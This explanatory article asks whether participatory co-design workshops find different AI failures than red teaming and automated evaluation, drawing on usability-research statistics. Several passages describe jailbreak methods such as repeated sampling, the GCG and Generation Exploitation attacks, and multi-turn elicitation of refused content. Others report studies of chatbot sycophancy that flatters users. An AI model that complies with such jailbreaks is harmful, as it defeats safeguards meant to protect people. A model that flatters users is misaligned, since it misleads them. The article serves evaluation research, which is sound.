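# Do participatory co-design sessions find different AI failures than red teaming?

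## What are co-design sessions, red teaming and automated evaluations?

Co-design sessions, red teaming and automated evaluations are three ways to look for failures in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In a co-design session, designers examine or shape a system together with affected users, the people who use the system or are subject to its decisions and who bear the consequences when it fails. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, to find its weaknesses before anyone exploits them or is harmed by them. In automated evaluation, software supplies the test prompts, judges the answers, or does both.

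Most companies that build large AI models use red teaming and automated evaluation. Researchers who favour participation often suggest that affected users notice harms that technical tests miss. This is plausible, but judging it means comparing what the different methods would find in the same system. That comparison requires a fairly exact idea of what people do in each method and what they look for.

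### What counts as a failure

A failure is any behaviour, design choice or use of an AI system that harms someone or defeats the system's purpose. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of how to repair the damage AI does, treats harm just as broadly, as a setback to the interests of a person or group that results from a system's design, deployment or use. A narrower definition that counted only bad answers as failures would automatically favour the methods that collect answers.

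It helps to sort failures by where the fault lies:

- A failure of output is a bad answer. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, give the example of an image generator that turned the prompt "people eating fried chicken and watermelon" into racist stereotypes of Black people.
- A failure of service is a system working worse for some people than for others, as when speech recognition mishears speakers with certain accents.
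- A failure of fit is a system that is wrong for the work or the life it enters, even if its answers are good. A correct warning about a drug interaction is useless if it reaches the doctor after the patient has gone home. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a scheme for reviewing clinical AI failures, makes room for such cases by listing the way staff use a tool among the possible causes and a redesigned workflow among the remedies.
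- A failure of purpose is a system that nobody should have built. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want reviewers to ask at the very start of a project whether the problem needs AI at all.

One event can belong to several of these categories, and other authors classify events differently. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reviews schemes based on whether a system works as advertised and schemes based on the stages of its life cycle. It also reviews a scheme, drawn from a repository of more than 1,500 incidents, that sorts by nine types of resulting harm, not by the failures that caused them.

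Any count of failures also depends partly on who judges whether a failure has occurred. One practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues described model failures as cases where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened". People mostly agree that leaking private data is a failure, but they agree much less about fairness. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. The cause was a hidden measure to counter image models' tendency to draw every chief executive as a white man, and the public argued about which behaviour was wrong.

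### A co-design session, step by step

*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of workshops in Scotland that followed the usual sequence. The workshops aimed to design tools that people without an AI background could use to audit AI systems. The test case was SPARRA, a model that predicts how likely a person is to need emergency hospital admission within the next year.

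The researchers advertised through posters, social media and the mailing lists of community organisations. From 96 volunteers they chose 12, aged between 20 and 74, giving priority to people from marginalised groups, and paid each of them £40 per workshop. They held three two-hour workshops in late 2024. Ten of the 12 came back for the second and nine for the third.

In the first workshop, the participants discussed who should audit such a system, when they should do it and what information they would need. They then filled in an impact matrix, a grid of the people the scores would affect and the good or bad effects on them, and the facilitators turned the bad effects into a list of potential harms. In the second workshop, the participants rated seven consolidated harms for likelihood and impact and tried to devise a way to measure the worst ones. In the third, they made simple screen-by-screen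 prototypes of the auditing tool.

The ratings were close, but inaccurate scores for patients with little access to resources clearly ranked as the top harm. This failure of service could delay their diagnoses. The participants proposed to check for it by comparing average scores between poorer and better-off patients, grouped by income or employment status. Neither the model nor the data behind it contains that information, so nobody could yet measure the harm, and the participants didn't run the predictor in any of the three workshops to see whether it was real. Such a session produces a reasoned suspicion, which may be valuable but is a different kind of evidence from a recorded bad answer.

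Sessions differ most in what the organisers give participants to examine, which can range from a description of a system, through sketches and prototypes, to a running model. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 participants at a conference had thirty minutes to analyse case studies that the researchers had based loosely on existing AI systems. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which reports co-design workshops with educators in Hawai'i, mentions earlier workshops and focus groups in which people examined text-to-image models and identified stereotyped pictures of non-Western cultures. Sessions that use a description produce lists of harms, ratings, notes and drawings, while those that use a running model can also provide examples of the offending outputs.

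### Where co-design comes from, and its neighbours

Co-design shares many of its techniques with participatory design, a movement that began in Scandinavia in the 1970s. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan et al., 2025) traces the movement to projects in which researchers worked with trade unions worried that computers would replace skilled workers or make their jobs less skilled. The central idea was mutual learning, in which designers learned how the work was done and workers learned what the technology could do. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) names two founding commitments, user participation and a concern with the politics of design.

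A modern session can use the techniques of co-design without its politics. Elmqvist and colleagues cite one review which found that most participation in AI projects comes late, after the developers have settled the core architecture, and another which found that most projects inform or consult people and few share decisions with them. Participants in a late workshop can still point out a failure of purpose, such as that the system should not exist, but by then the developers have already built it.

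Three similar methods are easy to confuse with co-design. A focus group gathers opinions, but its members don't normally take part in the design. A usability test checks whether people can complete set tasks with a given interface, but not whether the tasks are worth doing. In field testing, ordinary people use a system for realistic tasks while evaluators record and rate the interactions. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) gives field testing the role of measuring how often failures occur in regular use, once red teaming has shown that they can. In practice the methods overlap, and many published "workshops" are part focus group.

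### A red-teaming exercise, step by step

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar and colleagues recount that the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations. By the 1980s the US National Security Agency had red teams probing classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to attack their defences. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of red teaming their models, before the release of ChatGPT made the practice widely known.

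Singh and colleagues summarise most red-teaming exercises on generative AI in four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence.

Organisers begin with a target and a threat model, which is the list of harms, attackers and settings the test is meant to cover. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) sum up the threat model as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Organisers also have to choose which version of the model to test. They can use an early version without safeguards to see what the model is capable of, or the finished product to see what users will encounter.

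Red teaming exercises also differ in how much they tell testers to do. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise at the CAMLIS cybersecurity conference in October 2024, where testers used a dedicated interface to work on office software from four suppliers. They had to make it produce forbidden outputs in six categories of risk. The organisers had picked them from the thirty best scorers in an earlier exercise. Anthropic told its crowdworkers only to make the AI "behave badly" and let them decide what was harmful. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. It reports instructions that run from a single line to several hundred words and engagements that last from thirty minutes to two weeks. Its simulations also show that changing only the wording of the instructions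 changes the results.

Most attempts are typed prompts. A tester tries something, reads the reply and adapts. Many prompts are adversarial, meaning they are written to provoke a bad answer, though some exercises ask for prompts that look benign but still go wrong. Testers at OpenAI usually document each finding as a prompt and its response, with a category, a level of risk and notes on how they judged it. Staff then decide whether the example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. The final report may mostly describe how much testing was done. For example, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) mentions over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories.

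Researchers dispute whether all this should be called red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming was originally an exercise in questioning plans, and that AI companies have narrowed it to looking for flaws in finished models. Under their broader definition, a red team could also find failures of fit and of purpose. The comparison with co-design therefore depends on whether red teaming means what its theorists want or what companies mostly do. The evidence is overwhelmingly about what companies do. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that in this practice, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." Some organisers do recruit members of the public, or people from the group that a harm would affect. Recruiting from the affected group is called participatory red teaming.

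### Handing the work to software

Automated red teaming replaces the human attacker with a program, usually another language model. In the version Google DeepMind introduced in February 2022, one model wrote prompts, the target model answered them, and a classifier trained to detect offensive language checked the answers. This produced about ten times as many test prompts as Anthropic's study with crowdworkers. In newer methods, the attacker receives a score for each attempt and uses it to rewrite its prompt. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce a harmful response.

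A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that evaluators put to many models to compare their scores. Schwartz and colleagues note that most benchmarks for generative AI test one question and answer at a time, and that evaluators often use a language model to grade the answers. Some collections, called red-teaming datasets, consist of prompts written to make a model misbehave. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who make or use these datasets, and compares four common ones. AdvBench has 500 items and treats harm as a breach of the model's safety constraints, whereas HarmBench has about 2,400 test cases and follows a standard taxonomy of harms such as violence, hate and self-harm. A model's results on one may not predict its results on the other well.

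Many of these set-ups use a safety classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or safe, to judge the answers. The classifier is inexpensive to run and consistent, but it limits what the test can find, because a harmful answer that it labels safe isn't counted. Singh and colleagues warn that the models involved may link words such as "Black" or "Muslim" with negative terms, which leads to both false alarms and misses, and that people must therefore check the flagged answers. That check can remove false alarms, but to find the misses, someone would have to read the answers that the classifier labelled safe.

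Automated tests also originate with people. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its red teamers, had GPT-4 produce many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check how the system handled requests that broke its policy. If such a test later finds a failure, the person who wrote the original prompt deserves at least part of the credit.

The table compares the procedures and includes field testing because it covers ordinary use. The entries describe common practice, and nearly all of them have exceptions.

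| Method | Who takes part | The task | Stage of development | Object of the test | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-design session | Affected users and designers, often a dozen or so people | Say whom the system would help or hurt, and how to change it | Any stage in principle, often late | A description, sketch, prototype or running model, and the setting around it | Lists of harms, ratings, proposed measures, drawings |
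| Manual red teaming | Security specialists, subject experts, crowdworkers or the public | Make the system do what it should not | Mostly shortly before release, sometimes after | A running model or product | Prompts and responses, with category and severity |
| Automated red teaming | Engineers, who set up an attacking model and a judge | Generate prompts that draw out harmful answers | Whenever a model is available, with cheap repeats | A running model | Large sets of scored responses, attack success rate |
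| Benchmark | The authors of the questions; nobody during the run | Answer a fixed set of questions | Before and after release | A model, mostly one answer at a time | Scores and rankings |
| Field testing | Ordinary users and evaluators | Carry out realistic tasks | Once a working version exists | A system in use | Interactions and ratings |

### Two versions of the question

The claim that co-design and red teaming find different failures can mean that each method finds kinds of failure the other cannot, or, more weakly, that both can find most kinds but in different proportions.

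The strong form looks doubtful for failures of service. The Scottish participants put one at the top of their list, but Ahmad and colleagues report that red teaming at OpenAI also sometimes finds unequal performance and poor quality of service. The strong form is more believable for failures of purpose, because no single prompt and response can show that a system should not exist. The weak form is harder both to refute and to establish, since it needs counts from the same system under both methods, which workshop studies seldom have. *Queering the Audits* states that it made no comparison with a non-participatory audit and so cannot show that its method catches what technical audits miss.

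If the strong form is true, a developer who drops either method will miss some failures, however much effort goes into the other. If only the weak form is true, a larger or better-directed red team might find what the co-design workshop would have found, and the choice between the methods becomes a question of cost.

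## How could one tell whether two methods find different failures?

Two red teams testing the same AI system would produce different lists of failures, and so would two co-design workshops. So if a workshop and a red team produce lists with little in common, that alone doesn't show that the methods find different failures. Researchers in human-computer interaction ran into this problem decades ago when they compared ways of finding faults in software interfaces, and much of what they learned applies to AI.

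### Counting what two lists share

Overlap is the number of failures that both methods find, divided by the number that either finds. If method A finds 40 failures, method B finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists, then together they find 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 different failures. The overlap is 10/60, or about 17%.

The same counts can be used to estimate how many failures the system has in all. The technique, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a later catch is marked. Here A found 10 of B's 30 failures, or a third. If B's list is a fair sample of all the failures, then A found about a third of them all, and since A found 40, the total is about 120. The general formula is the product of the two counts divided by the number in common, here 40 × 30 / 10. The two lists together contain 60 different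 failures, so by this estimate half of the system's failures are on neither list.

An overlap of 17% means little without a baseline from two teams using the same method on the same system. If two such teams found 40 and 30 failures, with 12 in common, their overlap would be 12/58, or 21%. They would then disagree almost as much as A and B do. The difference between 10 and 12 shared failures could also easily be due to chance. If both teams drew their failures at random from a pool of 120, the number in common would typically vary by about two from one trial to the next.

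Overlap also depends on how long the lists are and how many failures there are to find. A list of 100 and a list of 10 can't overlap by more than 10%, even if the longer list contains every item on the shorter one. If a system had 1,000 failures, all equally easy to find, random lists of 40 and 30 would share only about one. A general-purpose chatbot is probably closer to that case than a calendar program is, so we should expect little overlap between small tests of chatbots.

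Capture-recapture is weak here because it assumes that a failure found by A is as likely as any other to be found by B, which is the point in dispute. Suppose the system really has 80 failures, of which 40 are bad answers and 40 are failures of fit. Method A finds 30 of the bad answers and 10 of the failures of fit, while B finds 5 and 25. If each method's finds are random within a category, they will have about 4 bad answers in common (30 × 5 / 40) and about 6 failures of fit (10 × 25 / 40). The counts are again 40, 30 and 10, and the formula again gives 120, which is 50% too high. Methods that favour different failures have fewer finds in common, and this raises the estimate.

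Let p be the chance that A finds a given failure and q the chance that B does. The estimate is roughly the true total multiplied by (mean of p × mean of q) / (mean of pq), so it is right only if p and q are uncorrelated across failures. If some failures are obvious to everybody, the correlation is positive and the estimate is too low.

So the same three counts fit a system with 120 failures and two methods that don't specialise, and a system with 80 failures and two methods that do. Running one of the methods again helps to tell these apart:

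| Expected count | 120 failures, no specialisation | 80 failures, specialised methods |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 40 | 40 |
| Found by B | 30 | 30 |
| Common to A and B | 10 | 10 |
| Common to A and a second A team that finds 30 | 10 | about 19 |

The 12 matches in the baseline are much closer to 10 than to 19, which is evidence against specialisation. Obvious failures would raise the figure in the last row too, so a real study would need more than one team for each method to test whether teams using the same method agree more than teams using different methods.

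### Real failures and false alarms

These calculations treat every item on a list as a real failure. In *Damaged Merchandise?*, a review of experiments on usability methods, Gray and Salzman (1998) insisted on separating hits (real problems that a method reports) from false alarms (reported problems that aren't real) and misses (real problems that it doesn't report). A method's thoroughness is then the share of all real failures that it finds, or hits / (hits + misses). Its validity is the share of its findings that are real, or hits / (hits + false alarms). If a system has 100 real failures and 24 of A's 40 findings are real, A's thoroughness is 24% and its validity is 60%.

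Thoroughness, the share of problems an evaluator finds, can be surprisingly low even for skilled evaluators. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, ran four experiments in which individuals inspected an interface and commented on it, and single evaluators mostly found between 20% and 51% of the problems. The true number of problems in an interface is never known, however. Sauro points out in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* that researchers usually divide by the number somebody has discovered, which inflates every evaluator's score and would give a lone evaluator 100%.

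Validity is harder still to establish. When method A reports a problem that method B doesn't, either A raised a false alarm or B missed a real problem, and comparing their lists can't show which. An experiment that Gray and Salzman describe came close to settling this. R. W. Bailey and associates took an interface in which experts had reported 29 problems by inspection and built a version that fixed all of them. They also built versions that fixed only the few problems they saw when they watched people use it. Fixing the first two of those problems made users faster. No later version improved on that, including the one with all 29 fixes, and a repeat with a graphical interface and 43 reported problems had the same result. Many of the experts' findings may therefore have been false alarms, although total task time could miss problems that annoy people without slowing them down.

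The equivalent difficulty for AI is worst when participants predict a failure that nobody has measured, such as the inaccurate scores that people in the Scottish workshop suspected. Nobody can yet tell whether such a prediction is a hit or a false alarm.

Plain counts also treat a misspelled word and dangerous medical advice as equal. Severity weighting addresses this by having evaluators score how bad each failure is, then adding up the scores instead of the failures. In the example with 60 failures, suppose the 10 in common each score 9 and the other 50 each score 2. The weighted overlap is 90/190, or 47%, so both methods found much of what matters. The result is only as reliable as the ratings, though, and people disagree about severity too.

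### Expert inspection against user testing

*User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) compared four methods on HP-VUE, a graphical interface to UNIX that Hewlett-Packard was about to release. Four usability specialists each inspected it alone and reported whatever they expected to cause trouble. A professional tester watched six people who were new to UNIX carry out ten tasks. A team of three software engineers checked the interface against 62 guidelines. Another team of three did a cognitive walkthrough, going through typical tasks and noting where the interface departed from what a user would want or know.

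The specialists reported 105 problems, the two engineering teams reported 35 each, and the user test revealed 31. Seven raters then scored the problems from 1 (trivial) to 9 (critical). The most severe third included 58% of the problems from the user test and 27% of those the specialists reported. The kinds of problems also differed, with inconsistencies between parts of the interface making up about a quarter of all the problems but only 6% of those from the user test.

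Gray and Salzman argued that this is much weaker evidence of a difference between the methods than it looks. Jeffries's team removed duplicates within each method's list but never matched problems across the lists, so nobody knows how much they overlap. Different people also used each method. Specialists did the inspection and engineers did the walkthrough, and two of the engineers who used the guidelines had already spent 20 and 40 hours using HP-VUE. Every method except the inspection had in effect one team, so a single unusually good or bad evaluator could account for its result. The raters could also recognise the user test's findings from phrases such as "users had trouble", and Jeffries and colleagues themselves thought this might have biased the severity scores.

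Gray and Salzman were wrong to write that the study contained no statistical analyses. It reports a significance test on the severity ratings and, in a footnote, chi-square tests on the differences in content. But neither test accounts for differences between evaluators, so the objection about people still holds.

Gray and Salzman found comparable faults in four other influential experiments. In one, by Karat, Campbell and Fiegel, user testing found 21 significant problem areas that the walkthroughs missed, while the walkthroughs found only 3 that user testing missed. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that the two methods act as "different types of sieves". User testing found nearly all the significant problem areas that the walkthroughs did, so a developer already running user tests would have gained little from adding walkthroughs. A single overlap figure does not show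 this imbalance, so a comparison should also give the number of failures that each method alone found.

A better test came in 2003, in the fourth of the Comparative Usability Evaluations (CUE) organised by the usability specialist Rolf Molich. He and Robin Jeffries persuaded 17 leading usability teams to evaluate a New York hotel's booking website, eight by expert inspection and nine by user testing. Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, sorted the roughly 600 reports into 145 distinct problems. Both groups had reported 72 of these (50%), the inspection teams alone had reported 34, and the user-testing teams alone had reported 39.

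That leaves 73 problems that only one method found. But 54 of them were each reported by only one team, so they would count as found by one method even if the methods did not differ. Lauesen and Musgrove therefore calculated what would happen if each problem's reports were distributed at random among the 17 teams. A problem with five reports, for example, would have a 16% chance of being reported by four user-testing teams and one inspection team. Five problems had an improbably large share of their reports from user-testing teams, compared with about two expected by chance. Two had an improbably large share from inspection teams, compared with about three expected by chance.

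Lauesen and Musgrove concluded that inspection and user testing were equally likely to find a given problem, with perhaps a slight edge for user testing. That may be a little too confident, since a test on so few lopsided problems could easily miss a modest difference. The conclusion also applies to top specialists who had a working website and could try it out as a user would. Lauesen and Musgrove expect inspection of early paper mock-ups to miss about half of the problems users run into. Even so, the study had many teams per method and matched their findings, and most of the apparent difference between the methods disappeared.

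### How much evaluators differ on their own

Usability researchers call this variation between people the evaluator effect. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, isolated it by giving four evaluators the same four videotaped test sessions, which kept the users, tasks and software constant. The evaluators found 93 problems in total. Only 20% of these were reported by all four evaluators, and 46% were reported by just one. Agreement was better on severe problems, of which 41% were reported by all four and 22% by just one. In the ninth CUE study, Molich gave 35 professionals the same five videos of people using a car-rental website. They found more than 200 problems, only a few of which appeared in more than half of the reports, and their severity ratings often differed widely.

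Sauro collected 33 such results, each the average overlap between every possible pair of evaluators or teams. The median was 27%, and the range was 4% to 75%. When evaluators had watched the same sessions, the median was 59%, though there were only nine such results. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* puts typical agreement at about 17% for studies that controlled little, the same overlap as between methods A and B in the example above. According to Sauro's compilation, pairs of inspection teams in the hotel study agreed on 10.5% of their problems, and pairs of user-testing teams agreed on 17%.

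These figures come from software interfaces, and AI testers may agree more or less than usability evaluators do. Even so, given these figures, an overlap of only a fifth between a workshop and a red team would be weak evidence that the two methods find different failures when the people, tasks and time spent also differed.

### What else changes when the method changes

*Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes* (2011), a critique of research on usability methods, describes a method as at best a guide to action. What people do with it varies, and a name such as "red teaming" settles even less than "user testing" does. At least five things besides the method can produce a difference between two AI tests:

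- People. If wheelchair users attend the workshop and security specialists do the red teaming, nobody can tell whether the method or the experience of the participants explains the results. Giving both tasks to the same people helps, but whatever they learn about the system in the first task will affect the second, so half of them should do the tasks in the opposite order.
- Hours. The three Scottish workshops add up to about 62 hours of participants' time. A red team that spends ten times as long should find more failures, including more that the workshop missed.
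- Instructions. Gray and Salzman put it bluntly: "you find what you look for". A red team with a list of six forbidden outputs will mostly report those six.
- System version. A workshop may discuss a prototype months before a red team attacks the finished product, and the developers may have fixed or introduced failures in between. Chatbots add a complication, because the same version can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time.
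- Matching. Somebody has to decide whether two findings are the same failure, and the decision can change the overlap more than the choice of method does.

Matching deserves the most suspicion because it is the least visible step. Lauesen and Musgrove, for example, counted unreadable text on two different screens as one problem. They arrived at 145 problems, while the organisers' own analysis of the same 17 evaluations arrived at 340. In a case study by John and Mashyna, which Gray and Salzman cite, a walkthrough predicted 18 specific problems and user testing found 37, with 2 in common, an overlap of 4%. John argued that sorting such findings into broad types makes methods seem to agree more than they do. A developer has to fix a particular item in a particular menu, so "there are menu problems" is no help. Capture-recapture estimates are very sensitive to matching decisions when matches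 are few. With 2 matches, the formula estimates 333 problems in John and Mashyna's interface, but it would estimate 666 with 1 match and 222 with 3.

AI findings can be matched in even more ways. A workshop note that a chatbot "talks down to disabled people" might match one recorded reply, fifty replies or a whole category called bias. A matcher who favors one result can increase the overlap by using broad categories or reduce it by treating each prompt as a separate failure. At a minimum, people who don't know which method produced a finding should do the matching by a written rule, and the study should report the overlap at more than one level of detail. Few AI comparisons even use the same system for every method, as a three-way test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did.

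### Why attack success rates don't settle it

Automated red teaming often yields an attack success rate instead of a list of distinct failures. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of these rates across exercises often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. The Microsoft researchers take their examples from jailbreaking, which means rewording prompts or altering settings to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

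Attack success rates are often based on different definitions of success. One published comparison reported a rate of 89% for a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation and 31% for an older one, GCG. GCG got one response to each harmful request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 under various settings and a scoring model picked the most promising one. If a request has only a 1% chance of succeeding each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. We therefore can't tell from the two rates which attack is better.

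Chouldechova and colleagues showed that repeating a request can by itself uncover many more failures. They took 160 requests from another study and sent each one, without any jailbreak, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The original study had reported 31% for single tries on the same model, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but repeating the plain requests worked about as well as the best jailbreak. The same effect would distort a comparison with co-design. Workshop participants who try a prompt once will usually miss a failure that occurs one time in a hundred, while a program that tries it hundreds of times will almost certainly find it.

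Some of the prompts may not be harmful. The 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests on political activities. They judged seven others borderline and two clearly fine. A high rate on such prompts mostly shows that the model answers ordinary questions.

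Then there is the judge, usually a safety classifier or a language model. If a is the true share of harmful responses, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful responses the judge catches) × a + (share of harmless responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − a).

Two equally safe systems can have different measured rates of harmful responses, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose both systems give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If the figures for the second system are 76% and 16%, the measured rate is 46%. The whole difference comes from the kinds of mistake the judge makes. This happens in practice. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of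 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% and 36%.

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only aims to show that a failure can happen. One recorded example is enough for that, without a rate. Examples are also more useful than rates for the comparison with co-design, because even a perfectly measured rate doesn't show which failures the attacks exposed. A hundred successful attacks may all exploit one weakness, and two exercises with the same 10% success rate may have found the same failures or entirely different ones.

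## Why might the methods find different failures?

To find a failure, someone has to think of looking for it, get the system to produce it, recognise it as harmful and record it. The chance of finding it is the product of the probabilities of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a red team has a 5% chance of thinking of a particular harm and a 90% chance of success at each later step. Its chance of finding the harm is 0.05 × 0.9³, or about 3.6%. Perfecting the last three steps would raise this to only 5%, while doubling the chance of thinking of the harm would raise it to about 7.3%.

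Two methods can therefore be equally thorough overall and still find different failures, because they are weak at different steps.

### Where each method can go wrong

Red teamers base much of what they look for on earlier lists. Practitioners who told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that they reused a dataset mostly also adopted its definition of harm. One of them favoured prompts about illegal activity over those about fake celebrity news, which seemed less severe. Automated tests that start from the same lists have the same gaps. The exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* was partly a response to critics who say in-house red teams favour developers' categories of harm over those users might name.

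Workshops can also miss failures because of who attends. *Designing AI for Online-to-Offline Safety Risks with Young Women* (2022) reports that most participants in a project on social matching apps knew little about AI, so the researchers had to start with examples of what it can do. These examples may have steered the participants' ideas. The people harmed may also be absent. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), most publicly reported incidents harm people who never chose to interact with the system, often because somebody else used it maliciously. A session with a voice-cloning tool's customers might never discuss harm to the people whose voices they clone.

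People can think of a failure and still not find it if their test can't produce it. Of the 22 practitioners in Alvarado Garcia's study, 19 worked with single prompts and answers. One of the other three pointed out that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions and then provide them over a longer conversation. A single-turn test will miss this whether a person or a program writes the prompts. Workshop participants who have only a description of the system can't get a bad answer from it. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) points out that the effects of an AI system often appear only after long use, so even with a running model, a two-hour workshop or red-teaming session may be too short to reveal them.

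The evidence on recognition is more direct. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automated judges assess the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 answers, 918 of which they rated harmless. One researcher read all the answers and counted 48 as successful attacks, 39 of which were among the 112 answers that split the judges. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48, including 23 answers to requests for misinformation, a category the tool doesn't have. The 48 are one person's judgement, however, and Wan and colleagues note that human judges have gaps too. For example, a programmer who can tell whether code would work may still believe an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

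People from the affected group may recognise harms that others overlook. *DisaBench* (2026), a set of disability tests that red teamers and disabled people developed together, covers pitying answers and advice to mask a disability. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) found that AI models gave comments lower toxicity ratings than disabled people did. But GPT-4 and Claude also gave higher ableism ratings than disabled people did, especially to comments that weren't ableist.

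Some harms are hard to recognise because they happen to you. Sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its users and agree with them, is the clearest example. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, even though such answers could worsen their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. People can knowingly prefer flattery, but *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites work by Noshin and colleagues showing that users are unlikely to notice it. Participants in a co-design session might well list sycophancy as one of the chatbot's strengths.

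A failure that someone has noticed can still go unrecorded. Red teamers usually stop as soon as harmful content appears, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), so their reports don't show whether anybody could have used it. An automated test may keep only a score. In a workshop, a quiet participant may never get to speak. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) capped each workshop at seven people because dominant voices hold up larger groups. Spoken remarks can also get lost. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) relied mainly on what participants wrote and drew, and did not systematically code the transcripts, so a remark that nobody wrote down could easily have been missed.

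### Searching a list and noticing what it lacks

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives the most developed argument about how testers think of where to look. Gaikwad argues that automation helps testers search a fixed threat model but doesn't help them notice what the threat model lacks. Automated attackers beat human red teamers on several standard benchmarks, but Gaikwad says these benchmarks measure how thoroughly an attacker does that search, and so rejects the conclusion some people draw that human testers are becoming dispensable.

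The argument is that people who write threat models build in their own assumptions, which at present means the English language, American and British law, and Western institutions. A test that follows such a specification rarely reveals a harm the specification left out. Making the attacker stronger doesn't change this, because searching the known categories gives an optimiser no evidence that another exists. Noticing the omission usually takes familiarity with a place where the harm occurs. Gaikwad calls the difference between the population a threat model is written for and the population that receives the system the "threat-model coverage gap".

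Gaikwad accepts that developers will hear about missing harms after release and add them, but argues that this depends on who can report a failure, and in what language. Incident databases, public collections of reports of harm from deployed AI systems, draw mostly on English-language news. If the victims of a harm can't get it reported there, a quick response to other reports won't help them.

Gaikwad compares this with two older cases. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and found that almost none of it involved breaking the mathematics. Criminals had exploited faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and staff habits. Other researchers later recovered secret keys by timing a computation or measuring the current a device drew, and broke systems by provoking hardware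 errors. Automated codebreaking improved throughout this period but produced none of these kinds of attack.

The other case is the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020, after hospitals had used oximeters for decades, Sjoding and colleagues reported that the device read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The calibration was sound for the people it was based on, but it could not show whether the device was accurate for anyone else.

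Both cases support the distinction between searching a list and extending it, but they give weaker support for consulting affected people. The papers on timing attacks and hardware faults came from researchers publishing at cryptography's own leading conferences, not from ordinary bank customers. Patients can't feel that an oximeter is reading too high, and only a comparison with blood tests showed the error. In both fields someone had to examine what the standard tests left out, but that person could be a specialist with a different background. Recording the problem wasn't enough either, since another team had documented the oximeter's bias in 2005 without prompting a fix.

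Gaikwad names three results that would count against the thesis:

- An automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators native to those settings do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread at random across languages and jurisdictions.
- Incident reporting shows no bias by language or access, and developers absorb non-English harms as quickly as English ones.

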